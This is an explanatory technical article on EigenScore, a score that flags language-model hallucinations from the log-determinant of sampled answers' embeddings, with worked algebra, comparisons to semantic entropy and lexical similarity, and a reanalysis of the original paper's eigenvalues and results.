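# EigenScore: the log-determinant of sampled answers' embeddings as a hallucination score

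## Finding wrong answers by sampling a model several times

A large language model will answer almost any question, including questions its training gave it little information about. Researchers call its fluent but false answers hallucinations. EigenScore is one of several scores meant to flag them without looking anything up. A program asks the model the same question several times, usually ten, and measures how much the answers differ. Chen, Liu and colleagues, from Alibaba Cloud and Zhejiang University, proposed EigenScore in *INSIDE*, a 2024 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They claimed that earlier scores lost part of an answer's meaning by using token probabilities or finished text, and that measuring the model's internal vectors would preserve it.

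Two of those earlier scores, lexical similarity and semantic entropy, use the same ten answers as EigenScore, so its value depends on how much it improves on them.

### Why disagreement is a clue

Before EigenScore, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) argued in *SelfCheckGPT* that if a model has learned a fact in training, its repeated answers will be similar and agree on that fact, whereas invented details will tend to diverge. In their example, a model continuing "Lionel Messi is a" gives most of the probability to "footballer" and almost none to "carpenter", because Messi appears so often in the training text. After "John Smith is a", the probability is spread thinly over many professions. The model still has to produce a continuation, and the profession it gives is likely to be wrong for the John Smith in question. If the model is sampled again, it may give a different profession.

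*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of error confabulation, meaning an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, in that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In the paper's example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (KRAS G12D), under identical instructions.

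In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) found that sampled answers from OPT-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, varied more in meaning when the model was wrong. They counted the distinct meanings among ten answers to each question. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the count averaged 3.89 when the model answered wrongly and 1.89 when it answered correctly. On CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied passage, the averages were closer, at 1.77 and 1.27. Both averages for correct answers are above 1, so the sampled answers sometimes disagreed even when the model was right.

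Some of that disagreement arises because a question has more than one defensible answer. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) uses the example of when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl. In 2023, both 2017 and 2018 were defensible answers, because the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season. A model with perfect knowledge could still split its answers evenly between the two years.

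Disagreement among the samples also doesn't settle whether a particular answer is right. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the question was who said "have you no sense of decency". The model's main answer, Joseph Nye Welch, was correct, but only five of the ten sampled answers named Welch. Four named Joseph McCarthy and one named "joe stalin". Lin and colleagues distinguish uncertainty, a property of the question that reflects how dispersed the model's possible answers are, from confidence, which applies to a single answer. EigenScore and semantic entropy both measure uncertainty, giving one number per question, yet researchers mostly test them on whether they predict the correctness of a single answer. Lin and colleagues think this is a mistake and report that confidence scores predicted correctness more reliably.

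A score based on disagreement between samples also misses false answers that the model gives every time. When Chen and colleagues asked LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, who has won the most Stanley Cups, every sampled answer was the Detroit Red Wings. The correct answer is the Montreal Canadiens. Farquhar and colleagues do not claim to detect such errors. They distinguish confabulations from errors that a model learned from bad training data or that come from systematic failures of reasoning, which can look the same to a user but have a different cause.

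### Tokens, temperature and hidden states

A model writes in tokens, pieces of text often three or four characters long. For each position, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The sampling program draws a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the question and the preceding tokens.

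Temperature, written T, controls how random the sampling is. The program divides every logit by T before the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Suppose an answer depends on a single token, with probability 0.8 for one candidate and 0.2 for another at temperature 1. The chance that ten samples all take the likelier candidate is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. At temperature 0.5, the two probabilities become about 0.94 and 0.06, and that chance rises to about 55%, although the model itself has not changed. Measured disagreement therefore depends partly on temperature, so raw scores taken at different temperatures cannot be compared directly.

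Kuhn and colleagues found on TriviaQA that raising the temperature T made the answers more varied but less accurate, and that semantic entropy predicted errors best at an intermediate value of 0.5. Chen and colleagues also sampled at 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1, and the answer they tested was a further one drawn at 0.1, close to the model's single most likely answer.

To compute these probabilities, the model first passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the token has a vector called its hidden state, which is several thousand numbers long in the models discussed here. Each layer adds to this vector, and the model computes the logits from the vector after the last layer. Comparing whole answers requires one vector per answer, called an answer embedding. This can be the average of the hidden states of all the answer's tokens, or the last token's hidden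 state alone, since that position can draw on everything before it. EigenScore takes the last token's hidden state at the middle layer and uses a determinant to measure the volume that the ten embeddings span.

A model's hidden states may carry information about uncertainty that the text of its answers lacks. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty measures, gives an example from a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result, while its hidden state lay near a direction associated with uncertainty. This single example does not establish whether the spread among ten hidden states also carries such information.

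### Three scores from the same answers

The oldest family of scores works on token probabilities. Length-normalised entropy, which Malinin and Gales proposed, averages over the K sampled answers how improbable their tokens were:

H = −(1/K) Σₖ (1/Tₖ) Σₜ ln pₖₜ

Here pₖₜ is the model's probability for the t-th token of the k-th answer, and Tₖ is the number of tokens in that answer (not a temperature). An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 contributes 0.164. Each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by another number below one, so without the division by length, long answers would look uncertain just because they are long. Kuhn and colleagues found that dividing by length made no difference on TriviaQA, where reference answers are a word or two, but made a large difference on CoQA, where lengths vary.

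A problem with this score is that probability also spreads over different wordings of the same answer. If a model splits probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital", its token probabilities drop even though only the wording is uncertain.

Lexical similarity ignores probabilities and compares the texts. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, trace it to work on machine translation by Fomicheva and colleagues in 2020. It is the average word overlap over all pairs of answers:

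L = 2/(K(K − 1)) × Σ ROUGE-L(yᵢ, yⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j

ROUGE-L measures the similarity of two texts by their longest common subsequence, which is the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. In its usual form, the score is twice the length of that subsequence divided by the combined length of the two texts, so it runs from 0 to 1. Low similarity between sampled answers is treated as a warning sign that the answer is wrong. The measure takes little compute, but it is crude because it compares wording, not meaning. "Paris is the capital of France" and "the capital of France is Paris" share a subsequence of four words out of six and score 0.67. "The capital of France is Paris" and "the capital of France is Lyon" share five out of six and score 0.83, although they contradict each other.

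Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, is an attempt to count meanings instead. The procedure starts by sampling the answers. A language model trained to recognise entailment then compares them, each together with the question, and two answers go into the same group if each entails the other. (The check has to run both ways: "Paris, in the north of France" entails "Paris", but not the reverse.) The probability of a group is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it, and the score is the entropy over groups:

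SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), summed over the groups c

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treated as three separate answers, these have an entropy of 0.94. Merging the first two, which mean the same thing, gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33.

The formula has changed, which matters when comparing published results. To estimate the entropy from samples, the 2023 paper printed a plain average of −ln P(c) over the groups. Farquhar and colleagues rescale the group probabilities to sum to one and weight each term by its probability, as in the formula above. For groups with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the plain average gives 1.20, compared with 0.693 for an even split, so it would rank the nearly unanimous question as more uncertain, while the weighted version ranks it as less uncertain.

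Farquhar and colleagues also describe a discrete version that needs no probabilities from the model. It sets P(c) to the share of sampled answers that fall in group c, and they found that it performed about as well. If nine of ten answers mean one thing and one means another, the score is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.325 nats, where a nat is the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms. If the ten answers split evenly between two meanings, the score is ln 2, or 0.693. If all ten have different meanings, the score reaches its maximum of ln 10, or 2.303.

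The table uses ten answers to the question of France's capital, some of which differ in wording but not in meaning. "Paris" and "the capital is Paris" share one word and have five words in total, so their ROUGE-L is 2 × 1/5 = 0.4. "Lyon" shares no words with either.

| Ten sampled answers | Lexical similarity | Counted semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × "Paris", 1 × "Lyon" | 0.80 | 0.325 |
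| 5 × "Paris", 4 × "the capital is Paris", 1 × "Lyon" | 0.53 | 0.325 |
| 5 × "Paris", 5 × "Lyon" | 0.44 | 0.693 |

Rewording four answers moves lexical similarity most of the way to its value for a model whose answers are split between two cities, but it doesn't change semantic entropy. Differences in wording had a similar effect on a real question in the list from Chen and colleagues, about which country the United States won its independence from. The model answered correctly, and its samples were a mix of "britain", "england" and "great britain". But lexical similarity was 0.415, below the cut-off of 0.489, so the answer was marked as a hallucination.

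The drawback is that semantic entropy depends on the grouping step. When Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment model against 300 hand-labelled answers, it was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Some errors occur because it is hard to define when two answers are the same. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The grouping step separated the year from the full date, so semantic entropy wrongly reported a confabulation. Lin and colleagues point to pairs such as "Olympia" and "Greece", given as answers to which city had Zeus as its patron god, which are neither the same answer nor wholly different ones. Grouping has to treat such a pair as one or the other, while the distance between answer embeddings can take any value in between, so EigenScore could in principle handle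 these cases better.

EigenScore needs more access to the model than methods based on lexical similarity or entropy. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 hallucination detectors, sorts the methods by the access they require. Lexical similarity needs only the text of the answers. Length-normalised entropy and standard semantic entropy also need token probabilities, although the version of semantic entropy based on counts does not. EigenScore needs the hidden states, which in practice restricts it to models whose weights the user can run.

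### How researchers test such a score

The usual measure of how well a score detects wrong answers is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and a random score has 0.5. For example, if three wrong answers have semantic entropies of 0.325, 0.693 and 0.943, and two right ones have 0 and 0.325, there are six pairs of a wrong and a right answer. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in five pairs and ties in the sixth, so the AUROC is 5.5/6, or 0.92.

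AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score or taking its logarithm leaves it unchanged. It also requires no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods whose scores are on different scales. For the same reason, a user cannot learn from a high AUROC at what score to stop trusting the model. As an example of typical figures, Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of task and model, against 0.691 for an entropy computed from length-normalised probabilities without grouping.

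All of this requires answers that have already been labeled right or wrong. With thousands of questions, the labeling is automatic, and the rules vary. Kuhn and colleagues accepted an answer if its ROUGE-L with the reference answer exceeded 0.3. Chen and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5. As an alternative, they accepted an answer if its embedding, from a separate sentence-embedding model, had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of the reference. Full-sentence answers always have little overlap with a short reference, so Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether the answer and the reference meant the same thing. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and dropped cases in which the tested model declined to answer.

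These rules can disagree about the same answer. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the question is where the body best absorbs iron, the reference answer is "in the duodenum", and the model answers "in the small intestine". They count this as a hallucination. Yet its ROUGE-L with the reference is 0.57, high enough to count as correct at either threshold, even though the two answers share only the words "in the". Liang and colleagues observe that papers often don't state their criterion for correctness, while others compare the resulting figures as though they measured the same thing.

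## What the log-determinant of sampled answers measures

EigenScore measures the volume spanned by the ten answer embeddings, which can be pictured as arrows from a common origin. The volume is zero when all the arrows point the same way and grows as their directions spread out. Chen and colleagues present it as a measure of how much the answers differ in meaning. For short answers, though, the algebra and the examples in their appendix show that the score is close to a count of the different strings the model produced.

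### The computation

Chen and colleagues compute the score in six steps.

1. The program samples K = 10 answers at temperature 0.5. At each position it draws only from the five likeliest tokens.
2. For each answer it keeps the last token's hidden state at the middle layer. In LLaMA-7B this is a vector z of d = 4,096 numbers.
3. It averages the 4,096 coordinates of each vector and subtracts that average from every coordinate. Call the centred vector x.
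4. It takes the inner product of every pair of centred vectors. These fill a K by K table, the Gram matrix Σ, with entries Σᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ.
5. It adds a small constant, α = 0.001, to each diagonal entry of Σ, which raises every eigenvalue by the same amount.
6. It finds the K eigenvalues of the result and averages their logarithms.

In one line:

E = (1/K) log det(Σ + αI) = (1/K) Σᵢ log λᵢ

Here I is the K by K identity matrix and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues after step 5. Each eigenvalue measures how far the set of answers extends along one of K perpendicular directions. Their product is the determinant, and the determinant of a Gram matrix is the squared volume of the solid that the vectors span. For two vectors at an angle θ, this is the squared area of their parallelogram, |x₁|²|x₂|² sin²θ.

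An example with two answers and four coordinates shows why step 5 is necessary. If both embeddings are (2, 1, 0, 1), the coordinates average 1, so each centred vector is (1, 0, −1, 0). All four inner products equal 2, and the eigenvalues of Σ are 4 and 0. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Adding α changes the eigenvalues to 4.001 and 0.001, and the score, which is their mean base-10 logarithm, is −1.20. If the second embedding is (1, 2, 1, 0) instead, its centred vector is (0, 1, 0, −1), which is perpendicular to the first. Both eigenvalues are then 2.001, and the score rises to 0.30.

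In the same toy case, an answer with the embedding (0, 1, 2, 1) has the centred vector (−1, 0, 1, 0), which points in exactly the opposite direction to the first answer's. The score is again −1.20, as if the two answers were identical, because opposite vectors lie on one line through the origin and so enclose no area. Real answers to the same question share most of their hidden state, so this case should rarely arise, but it shows that the volume is measured from the origin and not from the middle of the group of answers.

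### How far the score is an entropy

Chen and colleagues justify the determinant with a remark that it "represents the differential entropy in the sentence embedding space". Differential entropy extends ordinary entropy to continuous quantities by replacing the sum over outcomes with an integral, −∫ f(x) ln f(x) dx, where f is the probability density. For a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, with mean μ and covariance matrix C, the logarithm of the density is

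ln f(x) = −(d/2) ln 2π − ½ ln det C − ½ (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ)

To get the entropy, one averages this over x and changes the sign. The product (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ) averages to the trace of C⁻¹C, which is d. Hence

H = ½ ln det C + (d/2)(ln 2π + 1)

The last term depends only on the dimension, so ranking Gaussians of the same dimension by entropy gives the same order as ranking them by the log-determinant of their covariance. The remark is correct to this extent.

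C is a d by d matrix that describes how answers vary around their mean, but a program has only ten answers to estimate it from. Ten points can vary around their mean in at most nine directions, so the estimated C has at least 4,087 eigenvalues equal to zero. Its determinant is therefore zero, and the entropy is minus infinity whether the answers nearly agree or have nothing in common.

Adding α to the eigenvalues makes the entropy finite. It has the same effect as adding independent Gaussian noise of variance α to every coordinate, so most of the resulting entropy belongs to the noise. A standard identity shows how much. Let X be the d by K matrix whose columns are the centred embeddings. The Gram matrix is then XᵀX, and its large counterpart is XXᵀ. If v is an eigenvector of XᵀX with a non-zero eigenvalue λ, multiplying XᵀXv = λv by X gives XXᵀ(Xv) = λ(Xv), so the two matrices have the same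 non-zero eigenvalues. The larger one merely has d − K more zeros. It follows that

log det(XXᵀ + αI) = log det(XᵀX + αI) + (d − K) log α

where each I has the size of the matrix beside it. For d = 4,096 and α = 0.001, the last term is 4,086 × (−3), or −12,258 in base-10 logarithms. The log-determinant of the 10 by 10 matrix, by comparison, runs from about −27 to −10 in the examples that Chen and colleagues print. Since the term of −12,258 is the same for every question, dropping it leaves the ranking of questions unchanged, and it spares the program from working with a matrix of 17 million entries. Using the small matrix in place of the large one is thus a legitimate shortcut.

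XXᵀ is not the covariance matrix in the entropy formula either. To get a covariance of answers, one subtracts the mean answer from each answer, but the centring matrix of Chen and colleagues subtracts from each vector the mean of its own coordinates. This was unclear in their version of 6 February 2024, which defined the centring matrix using vectors of ones of length K. That length does not fit a d by d matrix and could suggest an average over the K answers. The revision of 21 October 2024 uses vectors of length d.

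The printed eigenvalues confirm the coordinate-wise reading. LLaMA-7B answered "electors" all ten times when asked what the German princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor were called. Subtracting the mean of the answers' embeddings from each one would have left ten zero vectors, giving ten eigenvalues of 0.001 and a score of −3.00. Instead, one printed eigenvalue is 4.877, the other nine are 0.001, and the score is −2.63.

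When all K answers are the same, the large eigenvalue is K times the squared length of their embedding, so it does not depend on disagreement. It is 5.235 for the unanimous wrong answer about the Stanley Cup and 2.110 for a question about the hero of a video game, where the model also gave the same answer ten times. The scores are −2.63 and −2.67. They differ by only 0.04 because only one of the ten logarithms changes, but some differences caused by disagreement are about the same size, as the next calculation shows.

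We can read Σ as a proper covariance matrix if we treat the ten answers as variables and the 4,096 coordinates as observations of them. Subtracting each vector's own mean is then correct, though Σ still lacks a division by the number of observations. The Gaussian formula applied to this matrix gives the entropy of a ten-dimensional distribution over the model's neurons. This quantity is coherent and falls when answers resemble each other, but it isn't an entropy of answers in the embedding space.

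The Gaussian assumption would remain doubtful even with the mean answer subtracted and unlimited samples. Random sampling affects only which tokens the model writes, and the same question and tokens always produce the same hidden state, apart from rounding. The embeddings of possible answers are therefore separate points, each with positive probability, and the differential entropy of such a distribution is minus infinity for every question. For a continuous distribution, the Gaussian formula would at least give an upper bound on the entropy, because the Gaussian has the most entropy of any distribution with a given covariance.

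A better defence of the determinant is geometric. Chen and colleagues also point to its use as a measure of diversity, for instance in determinantal point processes, which randomly pick a subset of items with probability proportional to the determinant of the items' similarity matrix. They therefore seldom pick near-duplicates together. This use does not require a Gaussian or an entropy. In EigenScore, what counts as a near-duplicate depends on α.

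### What repeated answers contribute

Short answers often repeat word for word, and the formula simplifies when they do. Suppose that the K samples contain m distinct strings, that string i occurs nᵢ times, and that G is the m by m Gram matrix of the distinct centred embeddings. The full matrix Σ then contains many identical rows. It has K − m eigenvalues of zero, and its other eigenvalues are those of the m by m matrix with entries √(nᵢnⱼ) Gᵢⱼ. Writing N for the diagonal matrix of the counts gives an exact result:

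det(Σ + αI) = α^(K−m) × det(N^½ G N^½ + αI)

When α is much smaller than the m non-zero eigenvalues, one can drop it from the last determinant, which then factors into the product of the counts and the determinant of G. Taking logarithms and dividing by K:

E ≈ (1/K) [ Σ log nᵢ + log det G + (K − m) log α ]

The counts nᵢ affect the score only through their logarithms. When K = 10 samples split between two distinct answers, the logarithms sum to log 9 for a 9 to 1 split and log 25 for an even split. In base 10, the even split scores higher by (log 25 − log 9)/10 = 0.044, whatever the two answers are. Subtracting the mean answer would not change this difference, because the one remaining eigenvalue would still be proportional to n₁n₂.

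A new string has a much larger effect. It replaces one factor of α (logarithm −3) in the determinant with a new, larger eigenvalue. For example, "substitute" and "a substitute" are two answers from the appendix that differ only by an article. With their embeddings, the score would be about −2.63 if all ten answers were "substitute", and −2.44 if one of the ten were "a substitute". Changing four more answers, to reach an even split, would raise the score only to −2.40.

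The first dissenting answer accounts for about 0.19 of the total rise of 0.23, and the other four together add 0.044. Semantic entropy computed from answer counts rises much more evenly, from 0 to 0.325 nats with the first dissenting answer and to 0.693 with the fifth, provided that the two answers differ in meaning. EigenScore therefore does little to distinguish a model that gives one stray answer from a model that splits evenly between two.

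The approximation breaks down when two distinct strings have almost the same embedding, since det G then approaches zero. The exact score covers this case too. If μᵢ are the eigenvalues of Σ before step 5, then

E = log α + (1/K) Σᵢ log(1 + μᵢ/α)

An eigenvalue far below α adds almost nothing to this sum, while one far above α adds the logarithm of its ratio to α. So although Chen and colleagues introduce α to make the matrix "full rank", it also sets how close two embeddings must be to count as the same answer in the score.

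At the other extreme, ten long answers are usually ten different strings. Then m = K, the term with log α vanishes, and the score depends only on the geometry in G. Any information the embeddings carry about meaning can affect the score most in this case. With answers of one to three words, m varies a great deal from question to question and largely determines the score.

### The eigenvalues in the appendix

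The appendix to *INSIDE* lists the ten sampled answers and ten eigenvalues for each of a set of questions put to LLaMA-7B, so these predictions can be tested by hand. Asked who the United States won its independence from, the model answered "england" five times, "great britain" four times and "britain" once. The printed eigenvalues are 4.468, 0.282, 0.039 and seven of 0.001. Their base-10 logarithms are 0.650, −0.549, −1.410 and seven of −3, which add up to −22.31. Dividing by ten gives −2.23, the printed score. Natural logarithms would have given −5.14, so the program used base 10, although the paper's formula does not specify a base.

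For the question about a good that can replace another good, seven samples are "substitute" and three are "a substitute". The two largest eigenvalues are 5.114 and 0.176, the other eight are each 0.001, and the score is −2.40. For the question of where the body best absorbs iron, the samples contain seven distinct strings. Seven eigenvalues exceed 0.001, ranging from 3.716 to 0.025, and the score is −1.40.

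Chen and colleagues flag an answer as a hallucination when its score is above −1.74. They chose this threshold to maximise the geometric mean of the share of wrong answers that are flagged and the share of right answers that are not. The table compares the scores for eight of their questions with this threshold.

| Question | What the ten answers named | Distinct strings | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
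| Most Stanley Cups | 10 × Detroit Red Wings | 1 | −2.63 |
| Good that replaces another | 10 × substitute, with or without "a" | 2 | −2.40 |
| US independence from whom | 5 × England, 5 × Britain or Great Britain | 3 | −2.23 |
| "Have you no sense of decency" | 5 × Welch, 4 × McCarthy, 1 × Stalin | 5 | −1.85 |
| Largest part of the motor cortex | 8 × the hand, alone or with another part; 2 × others | 5 | −1.69 |
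| End of the Latin mass | 9 × 1969, 1 × 1965 | 6 | −1.59 |
| Where the body absorbs iron | 6 × intestine, 2 × liver, 2 × fat | 7 | −1.40 |
| Ends of the Highway of Heroes | 4 × Toronto to Ottawa, 6 × other routes | 9 | −1.05 |

The scores rise with every increase in the number of strings. The two copies of the appendix contain 19 different lists of answers in all, and in 18 of them the number of eigenvalues above 0.001 equals the number of distinct strings. (In the exception, a list about wine-producing states, five strings gave nine such eigenvalues, so some answers that look alike in print must have had different embeddings.)

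The score also rises by a similar amount for each additional distinct string. Twelve lists contain more than one distinct string, excluding those that Chen and colleagues produced with feature clipping, which caps extreme activations during generation. In each of the twelve, the distance from the unanimous score of −2.63, divided by the number of additional strings, is between 0.17 and 0.24. For a list with m distinct strings, the rough rule E ≈ −2.63 + 0.2(m − 1) reproduces the printed scores to within about 0.25. This rule places the threshold of −1.74 between five and six strings, and the table's two five-string lists fall on either side of it.

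Chen and colleagues selected these nineteen lists as illustrations, so the lists cannot show how the score behaves over thousands of questions. But the link between distinct strings and eigenvalues follows from the algebra and holds for any question. The examples also show the size of the steps, which varies little with what the strings mean.

### Whether embeddings solve the paraphrase problem

Chen and colleagues say one advantage of EigenScore is that working in the embedding space "can effectively solve" the problem of answers that differ in wording but agree in meaning. For that to hold, paraphrases would need embeddings so close that their difference adds an eigenvalue negligible next to α. If nine of ten answers share a wording and one rewords it, the added eigenvalue is about 0.9 |x|² sin²θ, where θ is the angle between the two embeddings. In the appendix |x|² is around 0.5, so the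 added eigenvalue falls to α only when the angle is under 3 degrees, and even then the rewording raises the score by 0.03.

Real rewordings are much further apart. If a list has exactly two distinct strings, one can calculate the angle between their embeddings from the printed eigenvalues, assuming both embeddings have the same length. "Substitute" and "a substitute" are about 23 degrees apart. On the question about wine-producing states, eight answers were "California," and two were "california,", which are about 21 degrees apart despite differing only in the capital letter. That list scored −2.42, well above the −2.63 of a unanimous one. Its lexical similarity was 1.0 because that calculation ignored capitals.

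Meaning has some effect on the score. After feature clipping, the samples for a question about a Pink Floyd song were "freddie mercury" nine times and "claire torry" once. The embeddings of the two names are roughly 55 degrees apart. Clipping acts near the top of the network, so it can change which answers the model gives but not the middle-layer embedding of a given answer. At the same 9 to 1 split, naming a different singer raises the score by about 0.25, and dropping the capital in "California" raises it by about 0.18. Most of the increase from naming a different person therefore comes from writing a different string.

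A smaller change in the text can add less to the score. The six distinct answers about who said "I will not go quietly into the night" include "robert f. kennedy" and "robert f kennedy". The smallest of the six eigenvalues is 0.005, presumably because these two embeddings nearly coincide, and it adds only 0.07 to the score. The list about the number of seasons of a television series, which includes "3 seasons", "three" and "3 (2007-2009)", has the lowest average step of the twelve, at 0.17 per string. So similar answers add less to the score, but the embeddings don't merge them.

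The question of when the Catholic Church stopped saying mass in Latin shows most clearly how much this matters. Nine of ten samples gave the year 1969, in forms ranging from a bare "1969" to a full sentence about the Roman Missal, and one gave 1965. The score was −1.59, above the threshold. The samples about "have you no sense of decency" named three different people but scored −1.85, below it. An entropy over the years or people named would reverse this order, giving 0.325 nats for the Latin mass question and 0.943 for the other. Semantic entropy has a mechanism for ignoring the wording, though it might not achieve this in practice, given its trouble with BSkyB's launch date.

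By the paper's labels, EigenScore classifies the model's answers to both questions correctly. The reference answer to the mass question is "from 1967 onwards", so 1969 counts as wrong, and Welch is the correct answer to the other question. But the score on the mass question passed the threshold because the sampled answers varied in wording, even though nearly all gave the same year. Varied wording may itself be a useful sign that a model is unsure, so a score that responds to it could detect errors well. This would differ from the explanation Chen and colleagues give.

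An obvious remedy is to raise α, but a hundredfold increase to 0.1 would shrink the gap from 0.26 to 0.04 without reversing it. Using the printed eigenvalues, the mass question would then score −0.64 and the decency question −0.68. The embeddings of the long answers about 1969 really are far from that of the bare year, probably because the hidden state at the last token serves to predict what comes next, and that differs between a full sentence and a number.

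The example of American independence does not support the paraphrase claim, even though EigenScore accepted the correct answer and the four other scores that Chen and colleagues computed all rejected it. The three strings produced three eigenvalues well above α, so they did not count as one answer. EigenScore stayed low because three strings are too few to reach the threshold. Three unrelated answers, as far apart as the two singers and with the same counts of five, four and one, would have scored about −2.1 and also passed.

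### Logarithms and scaling in other implementations

Researchers can also compute EigenScore with LM-Polygraph, the open-source library used for the benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues. *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.eigenscore* follows the published formula closely. It takes the last token's embedding from the middle layer, subtracts each vector's own mean, and sets α = 0.001. It uses natural logarithms instead of base-10 ones, which multiplies every score by 2.303. The score for unanimous answers changes from −2.63 to −6.06, and the threshold changes from −1.74 to −4.01. The AUROC stays the same because the order of the questions does not change.

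Statistical libraries usually divide a covariance matrix by the number of observations minus one, which here is the embedding dimension minus one, or 4,095. Neither the paper's formula nor the code in LM-Polygraph divides the Gram matrix this way, but the printed eigenvalues alone do not show whether the program that produced them did. The embedding of "electors" would have a length of 0.70 and a typical coordinate of 0.011 without the division, or a length of about 45 and a typical coordinate of 0.70 with it. Measuring one hidden state in LLaMA-7B would show which is correct.

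The division matters because α stays fixed while everything else shrinks. For any divisor c,

log det(Σ/c + αI) = log det(Σ + cαI) − K log c

The last term is the same for every question, so dividing Σ by c changes the ranking in the same way as leaving Σ alone and multiplying α by c. If the original program divided by 4,095, its α of 0.001 corresponds to about 4.1 in the undivided formula, and LM-Polygraph's constant is about 4,000 times smaller relative to the embeddings.

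In that case, each additional string would add a further (log 4,095)/10 = 0.36 in base 10 to the library's score. The typical step would grow from about 0.2 to 0.56, while the difference between an even split and a 9 to 1 split would stay at 0.044. A paraphrase would have to lie within about 0.04 degrees of the original answer, instead of 3 degrees, before its eigenvalue fell to α. The library's score would be even closer to a plain count of strings, and its AUROC could differ from that of the original program on the same samples.

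The same dependence arises even when the code is identical. If one model's hidden states are ten times as long as another's, its Gram matrix is a hundred times as large, so α = 0.001 is a hundred times smaller relative to it. Chen and colleagues give a single value of α for all their models. A threshold such as −1.74 therefore applies to one model, one layer and one program, and a user who changes any of them must reset it using answers already labelled right or wrong.

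LM-Polygraph also replaces any zero or negative eigenvalue with 10⁻¹⁰ before taking the logarithm. In exact arithmetic no eigenvalue can be smaller than α, so this happens only if rounding errors exceed 0.001. A single replacement would contribute −23.0 to the sum instead of −6.9 and lower the score for ten answers by 1.6, about three-quarters of the distance between the score of a question with unanimous answers and the converted threshold.

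## The original experiments with EigenScore

When answers are short, EigenScore nearly counts the different strings, but it could still detect errors well if models vary their wording most when they are wrong. Chen and colleagues tested this on Meta's open models LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B. These models date from 2022 and 2023 and were not trained to follow instructions, so the results come from an early generation of language models.

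### Questions, rival scores and labels

The study used four sets of questions. CoQA (7,983 questions) and SQuAD (5,928) supply a passage to answer from, and Chen and colleagues removed the SQuAD questions whose passages do not contain the answer. For Natural Questions, or NQ (3,610), and TriviaQA (9,960), the model must answer from memory, without a passage. TriviaQA's reference answers are typically one or two words long, shorter than those in CoQA and SQuAD.

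Lexical similarity and length-normalised entropy used the same ten answers per question as EigenScore, drawn at temperature 0.5. A third baseline, perplexity, needs only one answer. In this study it is the average of −ln p over that answer's tokens, where p is the model's probability for each token. Chen and colleagues also tried an energy score, which researchers use with image classifiers to recognise inputs unlike the training data. The energy score did no better than chance on SQuAD for any of the three models.

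They ran every test twice, counting an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L was above 0.5 in one run and if its embedding similarity was above 0.9 in the other. The AUROCs below are percentages, so chance is 50.

### Main results

The table shows the AUROCs for LLaMA-7B with the similarity label.

| Score | CoQA | SQuAD | NQ | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 64.1 | 57.5 | 74.0 | 83.6 |
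| Length-normalised entropy | 68.7 | 70.1 | 72.8 | 83.4 |
| Lexical similarity | 74.8 | 74.9 | 73.8 | 82.6 |
| EigenScore | 80.4 | 81.5 | 76.5 | 82.7 |

EigenScore leads lexical similarity by 5.6 points on CoQA, 6.6 on SQuAD, 2.7 on NQ and 0.1 on TriviaQA. With the ROUGE-L label, its lead shrinks to 3.0 points on CoQA, 4.8 on SQuAD and 1.2 on NQ, and it falls 1.1 points behind on TriviaQA.

The other two models show the same pattern. Across the three models and two labels, EigenScore has the highest AUROC in all 18 comparisons on CoQA, SQuAD and NQ. It is never the highest in the six comparisons on TriviaQA, where perplexity is highest in five and lexical similarity in one. EigenScore's largest lead over lexical similarity is 8.9 points, for OPT-6.7B on SQuAD. On NQ, perplexity sometimes comes second. For OPT-6.7B with the ROUGE-L label, perplexity reaches 77.0 using a single answer, and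 EigenScore reaches 77.2 using ten.

Chen and colleagues report no margins of error. With 8,000 questions, half of them answered wrongly, the usual formula gives an AUROC of 80 a standard error of about half a point. With 3,600 questions, it is about 0.7. The error in one score's lead over another should be smaller than these figures suggest, because both are computed from the same answers and their AUROCs tend to be off in the same direction. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain a lead of five points on CoQA, but it could easily produce a lead of 0.1 on TriviaQA.

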